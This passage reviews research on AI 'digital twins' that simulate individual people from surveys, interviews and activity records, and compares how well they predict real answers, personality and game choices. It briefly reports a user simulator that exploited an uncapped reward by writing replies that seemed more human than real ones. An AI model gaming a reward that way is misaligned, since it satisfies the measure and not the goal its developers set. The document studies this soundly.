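Even a complete record can mislead when people do things they would rather not do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled users of online platforms as having both impulsive and considered preferences. If the next item is tempting enough, the user continues on impulse, whatever their considered preferences. Otherwise, their considered preferences determine whether they continue. The time someone spends on a platform therefore reflects both kinds of preference, but how much they benefit depends on the considered ones.

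Suppose Maya watches videos in the evening. On reflection, she values the first three at 4, 3 and 2 units, and any more at nothing. Each takes five minutes, which she could spend on something else worth 1 unit. If she acted only on these considered values, she would stop after three videos, with a net benefit of 9 − 3 = 6.

Now suppose the app starts playing the next video automatically. After the third video and each later one, she gives in and watches another with probability p. On average she watches p ÷ (1 − p) extra videos. If p is 0.8, that average is four, and she loses 4 units by watching them and gains nothing. The table compares this with an app that offers four more videos worth 2 units each and does not tempt her to watch any others.

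| Version of the app | Average time per evening | Net benefit to Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 minutes | 6 |
| Four more good videos | 35 minutes | 10 |
| Automatic play, p = 0.8 | 35 minutes | 2 |
| Automatic play, p = 0.9 | 60 minutes | −3 |

The second and third versions keep Maya watching for the same average time, but one leaves her better off than the original and the other leaves her worse off. In the last version she watches for an hour, four times as long as in the original, and would be better off not opening the app. A simulation trained on her viewing times could correctly predict that hour. But someone who used viewing time to measure how much she values each version would rank the worst one first.

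Other records might help. If Maya sets a daily time limit or deletes the app, that suggests she is unhappy with it on reflection. But she might also delete it to free up space. Treating the time limit as better evidence than the hour of watching is also a normative assumption, and Mindermann and Armstrong proved that assumptions of this kind cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

Activity records can also mislead for more ordinary reasons. Chen, Lu and colleagues note that shoppers often click to explore or compare, settle for "good enough" when short of time, and get distracted by promotions. Someone who opens 20 pages about prams may be expecting a baby, buying a present or writing an article. The records also cover only choices among the items the platform showed.

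### A field test at a bank

Companies can test whether simulations built from activity records are useful without determining what their customers value. A working paper from September 2026 by researchers at the consultancy Oliver Wyman and Columbia Business School reports two experiments at a bank, with about 330,000 customers in total. According to *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026), the bank's existing models helped select which customers would receive an offer. For some of these customers, the bank then used simulations built from account and spending data to help choose how to present the offer. The others received the bank's usual messages.

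The new process raised the number of customers who took up a payroll transfer offer by 25% and a credit card offer by 6%, though the credit card result was only marginally statistically significant. These are relative increases, so if 2% of customers had accepted each offer before, the new rates would be 2.5% and 2.12%.

The experiments measured real decisions by a large number of people, which most studies of simulations do not. But the customers in the new process also received a wider variety of messages than the others, which might have increased the response on its own. A third group that received equally varied messages, assigned at random, would have shown how much the simulations added. Oliver Wyman also funded the research and employs the paper's first 12 authors, who therefore have an interest in the result.

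A higher response rate also doesn't show that the simulations identified what customers wanted on reflection. In the bank's figures, a credit card that someone took on impulse and later regretted counts the same as one they had planned to get for months.

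## Turning what is known about a person into a simulation

Researchers have to decide how to give a model someone's survey answers, messages or purchase records. They can supply all the data, condense it into a description, reduce it to a few numbers or use it to train the model. The choice affects how well the simulation predicts and whether the person can check the assumptions made about them.

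Ruth, an invented example, is a retired bus driver who has answered several hundred survey questions. In one answer, she says she goes to church every Sunday. In a much later one, she writes that she loves singing in the choir but could do without the sermons. A researcher wants to predict whether she thinks shops should open on Sundays, and in fact she does.

### The whole record in the prompt

The simplest design puts everything Ruth has said into the prompt and tells a language model to answer a new question as she would, with no intermediate step. The prompt includes both facts about her churchgoing, so the model could work out that she has no religious objection to Sunday shopping. But it could also overlook one remark among hundreds of answers, and nobody can tell from its prediction whether it did.

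Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset for comparing such designs. It contains about 500 answers from each of 2,058 people, with 88 questions set aside for testing. When GPT-4.1-mini received the rest of a person's record as plain text, it answered the test questions with 71.7% accuracy. Putting the record into a structured data format gave 70.5%, and telling the model to reason first gave 70.4%. Using a summary of the record gave 68.0%.

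Most of that accuracy doesn't depend on the record. When Peng and colleagues used the same people's full records to predict their answers in new studies, the accuracy was 0.748, only slightly higher than with demographic facts alone or no personal information. But the full records noticeably improved the correlation between the predictions and people's real answers.

### Compressing the record into a value profile

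A value profile is a short description, in ordinary language, of the values that might explain a person's judgements. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) use two language models. The encoder writes a profile from some of a person's past ratings, such as which comments they found offensive. The decoder uses only that profile to predict how the person will rate new items. The researchers trained only the decoder, partly to keep the profiles readable.

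The measure of how much a profile retains is based on the probability that the decoder gives to the person's real answer. The "loss" is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it rises as the probability falls. Usable information is the amount by which knowing something about the person reduces the loss. The table shows the calculation for an invented yes-or-no question.

| What the decoder sees | Probability of the real answer | Loss, −log₂(probability) | Usable information |
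|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Past ratings | 70% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Value profile | 65% | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Here the profile preserves 0.38 / 0.49, or 78%, of the usable information in the ratings. In the real experiments, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved more than 70% on each of the four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, offensive chatbot conversations and moral judgements. These percentages can be high even when the past ratings contain little usable information, because they measure only the share preserved. In the moral judgements dataset, each "rater" is a single value, right or duty, so that result isn't about people.

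Past ratings predicted best, followed by profiles and then demographic facts. For political opinions, though, demographic facts did better than profiles because they included party affiliation. Combining profiles with demographic facts usually worked better than using either alone.

Much of what a person's profile contains also applies to other people. Sorensen and colleagues also assigned each person to one of a few shared profiles. Two shared profiles preserved 60% of the usable information for offensive conversations and 51% for political opinions. For offensive conversations, one profile described a high tolerance for offensive language and the other a strong reaction to negativity. With eight shared profiles, predictions on both datasets were about as good as with individual profiles. Shared profiles preserved much less of the information for hate speech, where people's judgements may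 differ in more ways.

Ruth's profile might read, "Values tradition and community. Careful with money." This leaves out the remark about sermons, and a decoder given the word "tradition" may well predict that she opposes Sunday opening. But Ruth can read the profile in a few seconds and cross out the word that is wrong.

Her edit would matter only if changing the words changes the decoder's predictions in a sensible way. To test this, the researchers gave a language model two profiles and two sets of predictions for the same item, and asked which went with which. For example, on a question about refusing a vaccine, one profile stressed the collective good and the other individual liberty. The model matched them correctly 80–96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers had picked the profiles whose predictions differed most, so smaller edits may have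 less predictable effects.

The test also doesn't show that a profile is true of the person. Sorensen and colleagues warn that several values could explain the same ratings, and that the encoder may output one of them arbitrarily. Ruth's profile listed tradition, but the ratings might equally have come from a love of company.

Evidence on whether compression costs accuracy is mixed. The summaries in *Twin-2K-500* lost 3.7 percentage points compared with the full record, but summarising Park and colleagues' interview transcripts made hardly any difference. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, even found a small gain. They divided each person's record into three profiles:

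- Background covers who the person is, and what they know and believe.
- Decision procedure covers how they reason and make choices.
- Evaluation covers their preferences and priorities.

For 100 people from *Twin-2K-500*, simulations based on all three profiles were more accurate than those based on the full transcript with two small models, by 1.27 points with GPT-5.4-nano and 1.19 points with GPT-5.4-mini. The three profiles also did better than an unstructured profile of the same length, but only the 1.05-point gain with GPT-5.4-nano was statistically reliable. Letting the model that wrote the profiles speculate more freely about the person made no detectable difference.

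Most of the gain came from the Evaluation profile. Adding it to the other two raised accuracy on purchase questions by 3.4 points with nano and 2.6 with mini, but had no detectable effect on questions about cognitive biases. Ye and colleagues describe this profile as what the respondent values, but its sources include budgets, attitudes to risk and what people had said they would pay for other products. The researchers put answers to the values questionnaire in Background instead. The gain is therefore better evidence that purchases can be predicted from a person's other preferences than that they can be predicted from values. The gain may also come just from giving the model more relevant text, since the researchers did not test an equally long addition of another kind.

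### Generating a backstory

A list of survey answers doesn't show how the answers fit together, so *SimVBG* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025) turns a person's answers and demographic details into a backstory, a narrative of the experiences that might have shaped the person. The data come from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and priorities. Several modules then use the backstory to predict the person's answers to other questions. Their design follows the Cognitive–Affective Personality System, a psychological theory in which a situation activates a person's thoughts and feelings, which then produce behaviour.

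SimVBG was over 10% more accurate at choosing a person's answer than a method that looked up relevant information about the person, on a test made from the same survey. It also improved as it received more of the person's history. The two methods differ in both the backstory and how the model processes it, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the backstory.

A story can also add things that the person never said. To connect Ruth's answers, a model might write that she grew up in a devout family and found comfort in the church after her husband died. If this is wrong, every prediction based on the story is also based on the mistake. Ruth could spot the mistake, but a researcher who saw only the story could not tell which parts came from her.

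*ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses interpretation instead of narrative. Fourteen language-model agents, each playing a sociological expert, read a person's World Values Survey answers and together write a consistent profile. In tests on 480 people from 12 countries, this improved "value generalisation" by 5.3% over existing methods. But people are not always consistent, and an expert looking for consistency might explain away Ruth's remark about sermons.

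### Preference weights that a person can edit

A simulation can store numbers instead of a description, each recording how strongly someone favours one quality of an option. The main difficulty is finding a manageable set of qualities. A computer can represent any text as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures aspects of its meaning, but the embeddings that Wojtowicz and colleagues used contain 4,096 numbers. Twenty choices are too few to show how each of those numbers relates to a person's preferences.

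The method uses a language model to reduce these 4,096 numbers to the ten dimensions mentioned earlier. The model writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, groups the reasons into themes such as privacy, efficiency and respect for tradition, and judges which option in a pair has more of each. From these judgements, the method calculates every option's score on each theme and finds the combination of the 4,096 numbers that best reproduces those scores. Ten weights then represent a person's preferences, and the noisy-choice model turns them into predictions.

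Suppose Ruth makes 20 choices between responses to moral dilemmas. She often picks the one that keeps up a family custom, because she likes having everyone together. The model infers that she values tradition, shows her this inference in words, and she corrects it. It then looks for the weights that minimise:

misfit to her choices + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights) + (μ/2) × (sum of squared gaps between the weights and those implied by her corrections)

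The λ term keeps a few choices from producing extreme weights. The μ term sets how much her corrections count, and they have no effect when μ is 0. In a hypothetical new dilemma, one response scores one unit higher on tradition and the other scores one unit higher on privacy.

| | Before Ruth's correction | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on tradition | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Weight on privacy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
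| Chance that she picks the traditional response | 57% | 45% |

The weight on tradition doesn't fall to zero, because her choices still count as evidence. For the real dilemmas, the best predictions usually came from a μ between 0.01 and 1, while the version that participants used had a μ of 2. Corrections therefore deserved some influence, but less than they had in that version. They helped most after the first few choices, when the model had little other evidence, and helped less as choices accumulated.

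The weights record how much Ruth cares about one thing compared with another, which a profile usually loses. But they can't record anything outside the ten dimensions, such as the fact that she likes choirs and dislikes sermons. The method also needs a new set of dimensions for each kind of choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test whether weights learned from one kind carry over to another, so Ruth's answers to moral dilemmas may not help predict her opinion on shop hours.

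The readable dimensions predicted choices at least as well as the statistical ones. Yet for dilemmas and films, they cover only about 15% of the variation between the options' embeddings, roughly half of what the best ten statistical dimensions cover. Much of the variation they leave out presumably doesn't matter to people when they choose.

### Choosing which answers count as evidence

Another way to shorten a record is to give the model only the answers that bear on the question, in the person's own words. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, using a long-running panel of Dutch households. They used 500 people's answers to the panel's one-off surveys from before 2023 to predict their answers to its regular surveys in 2023. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 matched a person's answer exactly.

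| Information about the person | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| None | 47.8% |
| 34 background facts, such as age and income | 50.7% |
| Background and a written profile of earlier answers | 52.1% |
| The same, plus earlier answers that share words with the new questions | 52.9% |
| The same, plus earlier answers with similar meaning instead | 53.1% |

Adding selected relevant answers to the profile raised the score by about a point, and adding everything the person had said in earlier surveys to the background facts raised it by 2.4 points. But similarity is only a rough guide to relevance. A search for answers similar to "Should shops open on Sundays?" would probably find that Ruth goes to church every Sunday but miss what she thinks of the sermons.

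In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) instead learn which answers matter by testing them. They predicted whether people from *Twin-2K-500* would buy a product at a given price. They gave a language model the purchase questions, without the answers, and it suggested six characteristics that might affect people's choices. For each characteristic, the model collected related answers from the rest of the person's survey. The researchers then made predictions for 20 people and 20 products with and without this evidence, and kept a characteristic only if it raised accuracy.

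The two that survived were spending restraint, based on four answers, and a taste for distinctive brands, based on three. The model also wrote a rule for when to use each. In one case, someone who avoided mainstream brands considered a $12.98 bag of chicken wings from a supermarket's own label. Given the full transcript, the simulation predicted that they would buy it, but given the selected answers, it correctly predicted that they would not.

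The researchers tested the method on 30 other people and 20 other products. The people had answered the purchase questions twice and given the same answer 85.0% of the time. With the full transcript, GPT-5.4-nano matched 57.3% of the answers from the first survey and 55.8% from the second. With the seven selected answers and the rule, it matched 62.3% and 62.6%. Three other models given the full transcript, including the larger GPT-5.4, scored between 58.6% and 60.8%.

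In this task, the shorter and more readable version was also more accurate. A person can see which of their answers the simulation received and how the rule was meant to apply them, although Deng and colleagues caution that this doesn't show how the model computed its prediction.

A result in an appendix suggests that the gain may depend less on personal information than it first appears. The researchers trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, on the real purchase answers of the first 20 people. The tree received facts about each product and the seven personal answers, and was right 65.8% of the time on the new people and products, more often than the language model. But when the researchers shuffled the personal answers between people, none of the tree's yes-or-no predictions changed, so it was using only the product facts to make them.

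A second tree, which used a score for each of the two characteristics instead of the seven answers, reached 68.5%, compared with 65.2% when the scores were shuffled. So the selected evidence contains information about individuals, which improved the result by about three points here, but knowing which products people tend to buy helps much more. Deng and colleagues found no detectable benefit from personal evidence when they applied the same approach to questions about cognitive biases.

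### Matching what a person says or how they say it

A simulation that writes free text, rather than choosing survey answers from a fixed list, can copy someone's jokes and emojis and still support a policy they oppose. Such a simulation usually learns by imitation, with the model trained to reproduce people's real replies word by word. Most of that task is matching their wording, so the model can improve at it without learning what people think.

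Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLM*, train a model to infer a person's state of mind before writing a reply as that person. The model receives a post and a profile of the person, usually based on up to 20 of their earlier replies. It describes the person's likely beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and way of communicating, then writes the reply. During training, a second language model compares these descriptions with the person's real reply and gives higher scores to those that fit it. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring descriptions and replies more likely.

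The researchers tested this on news comments, book reviews, emails and three other kinds of writing. A language model scored how well each simulated reply matched the main points of the real one.

| How the researchers trained the model | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 9.5 |
| Imitation of real replies | 6.5 |
| Reward for matching the content of replies | 10.4 |
| Reward for matching states as well (HumanLM) | 13.2 |

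Training the model to imitate people made it perform worse than no training. Its replies copied people's tone well but were too long and often took the opposite side. Rewarding the states helped, though even the best score was low.

In a live test, 111 people each wrote a reply to a Reddit post before comparing it with three simulated replies, so the simulations could not influence the opinions they gave. Of these people, 41.4% found HumanLM's reply the most similar to their own, while 30.6% chose the untrained model's and 27.9% chose the reply from the model rewarded only for content.

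It is less clear that HumanLM identifies what people were thinking. Wu and colleagues did not ask the original writers about their states. The second language model inferred them from the replies, so if it missed sarcasm in a comment, it would reward the wrong description. Most of the six dimensions also describe a reaction to one post. "Empathy towards victims" can explain a comment about a wildfire without being a lasting priority. On Reddit posts about personal problems, the quality of a reply depended most on getting the person's goal and stance right.

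Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, object to matching a single reply at all, since the same person could have said many other things. They reward a simulation for being hard to tell from the person. A language model sees some of the person's earlier messages, the real reply and the simulated one, and rates from 1 to 7 which is more likely to be real, with 7 strongly favouring the simulation. The reward is:

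(the smaller of the rating and 5, minus 1) ÷ 6

Ratings above 5 earn nothing extra. Without this limit, the simulation learned to write replies that seemed more human than the real ones.

The researchers compared this with a reward for similar content, adapted from HumanLM but without its reward for states. They then showed 360 participants a real reply and a simulated one, along with some earlier messages from the person being simulated. The table shows how often participants mistook the simulated reply for the real one.

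| Training | Chats with AI assistants | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Reward for being hard to tell apart | 57% | 50% |

The new reward did better than the content reward in chats, but the difference on Reddit was within the margin of error. The judges were strangers who had read only a few messages, and a friend might have noticed more.

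The two rewards performed about equally on a separate score for similar content, so sounding more like the person did not make the content less similar. But it did not guarantee similar content either. On Reddit, GPT-5 covered more of what people had actually said than the specially trained models did, though its long, cautious replies were easy to recognise as a machine's. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues replaced a person's earlier messages with a short description of their traits, the simulation still sounded about as human, but what it said was less similar to what the person had said.

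## Simulations compared with the people they copy

The most direct way to test a simulation is to ask it and the person it copies the same new questions. Two projects have done this with more than a thousand people each, and their results seem to conflict. Park and colleagues found that a long interview and a survey made simulations far more accurate than demographic facts did. Peng and colleagues gave simulations about 500 answers per person and found almost no gain in accuracy.

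### Matching survey answers

After the two-hour interview, each of Park and colleagues' 1,052 participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey and a 44-item personality questionnaire. They also played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The 2024 version of the study used GPT-4o for the simulations, and the November 2026 version uses Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers scored 150 of the survey questions, leaving out 27 that nearly repeated an interview question. When they gave a simulation someone's survey answers, they removed the ones it had to predict.

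| What the model received | Survey answers matched | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (most common answer for everyone) | 59.3% | 0% |
| A paragraph of self-description | 59.7% | 2% |
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The same, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 79% |
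| The people themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The last column shows the share of the gap between the most-common-answer baseline (59.3) and people's own retest agreement (79.5) that each method closes, calculated as (accuracy − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3). The combined simulation closes about two-thirds of this gap. The demographic simulation closes a twentieth, even though the five facts it uses include party and political ideology.

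The 2024 version became known for a higher figure, 85%, which is the simulations' agreement with people's answers divided by those people's agreement with themselves on a retest. Always guessing the most common answer already scores 75% on this ratio. Park and colleagues have since rescored the GPT-4o interview simulations on the 150 questions. The simulations matched 65.6% of answers, which is 83% of retest agreement but only 31% of the distance in the table between the most common answer's score and retest agreement.

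Even the newer figures may slightly overstate how well the survey-based simulations perform. The survey answers in the prompt came from the same sitting as the answers the model had to predict, so a passing mood or a misreading could have affected both. The combined simulation drops to 70.7% and the survey simulation to 67.7% when they are scored against the answers people gave two weeks later. The interview simulation drops less, to 68.5%.

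The fine-tuned model, the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, had an advantage over the others because the researchers trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict, along with their interviews and surveys. When trained on demographic facts alone, the same model reached only 62.2%, so most of the gain came from the personal material. But this method can't predict answers to a question that nobody has been asked yet.

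Similar accuracy is possible without a language model. The researchers trained decision trees to predict a person's answer to each question from their other survey answers and demographic facts, again using about 840 other participants' answers to that question. The trees reached 72.6%, almost the same as the combined simulation. When trained on only 200 people's answers, they reached 69.8%, about the same as an interview simulation. Making good use of the interviews did require a language model. Trees given a numerical summary of each transcript instead of survey answers scored 61.6%.

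### Facts, attitudes and how much interview is needed

The overall score mixes questions about whether someone supervises people at work with questions about abortion. Park and colleagues separated the two kinds of question and used kappa to measure agreement beyond chance.

| Type of question | Interview | Survey | Both | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and voting | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
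| Social and moral attitudes | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Self-descriptions, such as health and social class | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Facts and behaviour | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Interviews worked best for facts and self-descriptions and worst for social and moral attitudes, where a person's values would be most likely to show. One reason may be that the script spends a lot of time on jobs, bills, health and who lives in the house, and allows 80 seconds for its last question, "What do you value the most in your life?" Survey simulations did better on attitudes, probably because they were given the person's answers to similar questions. As a measure of how well values are simulated, the 72.8% is a little high, because facts about people's lives help to raise it.

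This study's survey and other tests did not include a questionnaire like Schwartz's, so nobody can tell from its results whether a simulation ranks a person's values correctly.

The researchers deleted a random 80% of the questions and answers from each interview transcript, leaving roughly 1,300 of the 6,500 words that a typical participant spoke. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which preserved about three-quarters of the full interview's advantage in accuracy over demographic facts. A 24-minute interview might not do as well, because the remaining fifth came from the whole two hours, and people may say things in the second hour that they wouldn't say in the first twenty minutes. On the other hand, an interviewer with 24 minutes could choose the questions, whereas the deletion was random.

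The people who came back after two weeks were also easier to predict than those who didn't. The combined simulation matched 68.3% of the answers from another 415 people who completed the interview but not the second round. Its lead over the demographic simulation was nearly the same in both groups, at 11.8 points for these people and 12.4 for those who came back.

Three of the researchers cofounded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, and they registered their main hypotheses in advance. One of those hypotheses, about the games, was wrong.

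### Personality traits

On the Big Five traits, each scored from 1 to 5, the combined simulation was off by an average of 0.47 points. The interview simulation was off by 0.57 and the demographic simulation by 0.65, no better than giving everyone the sample's average. People's own scores changed by 0.30 between the two sessions.

The correlations within one person, across the five traits, look much better, but much of that can come from knowing what people in general are like, as the demographic simulation's error suggests. The demographic simulation scored 0.73, the interview simulation 0.83 and the combined one 0.86, against 0.95 for people's retest. Across people, the interview simulation's correlation averaged only 0.56, against 0.86 for people's retest. Youyou and colleagues happened to report the same 0.56 for predictions from Facebook likes.

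### Choices with money at stake

The games test something that surveys can't, which is what people do when kindness costs them money. Park and colleagues used five:

- In the dictator game, a player divides $5 between themselves and a stranger, who has no say.
- In the trust game, a player sends any part of $3 to a stranger, and the researchers triple it.
- In the second half of the trust game, a player who has received the tripled money decides how much to send back.
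- In the public goods game, four players each choose how much of $4 to put into a common pot, which the researchers double and split equally.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get $6 if both cooperate and $4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets $2 and the other $8.

Participants knew that one of the games would determine their bonus, but not which one.

Rich records did not reduce the average error of the predictions. With every choice rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the error was 0.27 for the demographic simulation, 0.28 for the interview simulation and 0.29 for the combined simulation. Predicting the sample's average for everyone gives an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The correlation across people rose slightly, from 0.04 with demographic facts to 0.11 with interviews, but the correlation between people's choices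 and their own earlier ones was 0.44.

The survey simulation was given each participant's answer to a question on whether most people can be trusted. Yet its predictions of how much participants would send in the trust game had a correlation of 0.13 with the amounts they actually sent.

One possible reason for this is that people's stated attitudes may be a poor guide to how they act when money is involved. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture "expressed values" without showing how these become behaviour under different incentives. The model may also have made little use of the personal information it was given. When the researchers gave it no information about the person, it sent half the money in the trust game, put half into the common pot and always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. With personal information, its choices mostly stayed close to these.

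| Average choice | People | Interview and survey | Demographic facts | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of money sent in the trust game | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Share put into the common pot | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 64% | 70% | 98% | 100% |

Fine-tuning helps to separate these explanations because it can correct the model's default tendencies. Training on other participants' choices reduced the error to 0.24, but it did so by making the model give nearly everyone the same answer. A version trained with only demographic facts did almost as well, at 0.25. So even after the model had learned how people usually play, the interviews and surveys did little to help it tell players apart. This suggests a real gap between what people say and what they do, although about 840 training examples may be too few to find a subtle connection.

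People made the same choice two weeks later only 53% of the time, and some may not have understood the payoffs. The average participant gave the usual answer to 8.5 of the 12 questions that checked their understanding. A player who thinks that money in the pot is lost will contribute nothing, however generous they are, so a single game is also a rough guide to anyone's values.

### Eight distortions in a simulated sample

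A set of simulations can be fairly accurate about each person and still misrepresent the group. Park and colleagues measured eight ways this happens. "Gap closed" is how much of the demographic simulation's distortion disappears when the model receives the interview and survey.

| Distortion | Demographic facts | Interview and survey | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages are off (in standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
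| Answers vary too little (spread relative to people's) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Too many or too few people choose each option (distance in answer steps) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Answers to different questions are too closely linked (average correlation) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Opinions collapse onto one dimension (its share of all variation) | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Attitudes follow ideology too closely (average correlation) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
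| Experimental effects are too large (ratio to people's) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Game choices are too "rational" (excess over people's) | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The median reduction is 53.5%, and fine-tuning on the full records raises it to 69%. No distortion disappears completely with prompting alone.

In three of the rows, people appear more consistent than they are. One participant was a Republican who agreed with the party on immigration but supported abortion rights and legal marijuana. A simulation that relies on the word "Republican" will get his or her views on abortion and marijuana wrong, and in a whole sample of such simulations, everyone's opinions will appear to match their party's. A researcher who inferred values from that sample would conclude that a single left–right value explains far more than it does.

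Some of the distortion comes from prediction itself. A forecaster who is unsure about someone will guess a typical answer, so forecasts vary less than people's real answers. The decision trees' predictions varied 0.85 times as much as people's answers, about the same as the combined simulation's, and the links between questions were 1.45 times as strong as in the real data. In the combined simulation the links were 1.74 times as strong, so the language model adds some exaggeration.

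The experiments show that simulations can exaggerate an effect enough to mislead a researcher planning a study. In one, participants read about a nursing home employee who had switched patients' medications, either on purpose or by accident, and then chose what to do next, such as giving an opinion on blame and punishment or taking a quiz. Those who read that the switch was deliberate chose the blame task more often. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations among people and 0.93 among interview simulations. A researcher who used the simulated effect to plan a study would recruit 20 people per group, but the real effect requires 94. With 20, the chance of detecting the real effect would be about one in four.

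In another of the experiments, people showed almost no effect, but the demographic simulations produced a statistically significant one. The simulations still got the order of the five effects roughly right, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effect sizes for the combined version. But with only five experiments, the margin of error runs from 0.22 to 0.99. An earlier version of the paper reported a correlation of 0.98 for GPT-4o, which fell to 0.68 when the researchers corrected a mistake in their code.

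The last row of the table shows how much further the simulations leaned than people did towards the choice that the researchers calculated would earn the most in each game. In the trust game that choice is to send everything, because receivers returned 47% of the tripled money on average, or $1.41 for each dollar sent. The simulations sent less than people did, so they were less "rational" in that game. Nearly all of the combined simulation's score comes from the public goods game, where it contributed 0.56 of its money and people contributed 0.74. The model contributes half when it knows nothing about the person, so the "hyper-rationality" could be mostly a tendency to split money evenly.

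### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues worked with the people in *Twin-2K-500*. *Twin-2K-500* had reported that simulations reached 88% of retest accuracy in a first test. Like the 85% for interviews, this figure gave little idea of how much the personal records contributed, because the test included no demographic simulation for comparison.

In the new project, based mainly at Columbia University, 23 researchers each brought questions from their own field and invited the people in the dataset back for 19 new studies. 1,784 people took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how people felt about hiring algorithms and whether they would share a piece of misinformation. Many of the questions had never been published, so their results could not have been in the model's training data.

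| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Using the full record instead of demographic facts improved accuracy by less than the margin of error. It did improve the correlation, but only to 0.20, a weak relationship that Peng and colleagues compare to the one between height and intelligence. Noise in people's answers can't explain much of this weakness. Even if people's answers correlated at only 0.5 with their own repeat answers, Spearman's correction would raise the figure only to 0.28. The records included answers to a values questionnaire, among much else, so knowing what people had said about their values did not make their answers to new questions easy to predict.

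Correlations were above average for questions about cognitive skills, technology, personality and conflict, and below average for questions about politics. They were also lower for questions with a more socially acceptable answer, which the simulations tended to choose.

Peng and colleagues grouped the errors into five distortions:

1. **Insufficient individuation.** The simulations' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
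2. **Stereotyping.** Simulations with full records answered much as simulations with only demographic facts did.
3. **Representation bias.** They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
4. **Ideological bias.** They were more trusting of other people than their originals were, and more accepting of hiring algorithms and targeted advertising.
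5. **Hyper-rationality.** They knew facts that people didn't, for instance about fees and surcharges, and avoided some common errors of judgement.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the full-record simulations differed from the demographic ones by an average of 0.132 and from the real people by 0.252. This is weaker evidence of stereotyping than it looks, because people's answers contain random variation and the simulations' contain very little. Two sensible forecasts of the same noisy answer will usually be closer to each other than to the answer. The small gain in correlation is better evidence that the model made poor use of the record.

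People tend to stick with whatever option is already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. The simulations showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment that their training data probably described, but not in a new experiment designed to produce it. They may have been repeating the literature on human behaviour rather than predicting what these particular people would do, which is why it matters to test simulations on new questions.

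### Why the two projects disagree

The two sets of results have given the public opposite impressions. The 85% figure suggested near-copies, while *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reported a finding that digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they are modelled on. Researchers have tested some of the possible reasons.

*Twin-2K-500* has no interviews, but that can't explain much of the difference between its results and those of Park and colleagues. Their simulations built from surveys did as well on the General Social Survey as those built from interviews.

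A better model doesn't explain much either. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1. Their highest correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers set to zero. In the other project, replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 raised the combined simulation's accuracy by 4.5 points and the demographic simulation's by 4.2, so having a rich record added about 12 points with both models. Neither project ran Opus 5.5 on the mega-study's questions, so the model could still have a small effect.

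Part of the disagreement comes from how the correlations are calculated. Park and colleagues' headline correlations for personality and games are within each person, while Peng and colleagues correlate across people. Switching from the first method to the second on the same data lowers the interview simulation's correlation from 0.83 to 0.56 on personality and from 0.48 to 0.11 on the games. On the survey, however, the combined simulation's correlations across people were 0.64 for questions with ordered answers and 0.76 for yes-or-no questions. These figures estimate the correlation between the opinions underlying the answers, which tends to be higher than the correlation between the answers themselves, but they are still far above 0.20.

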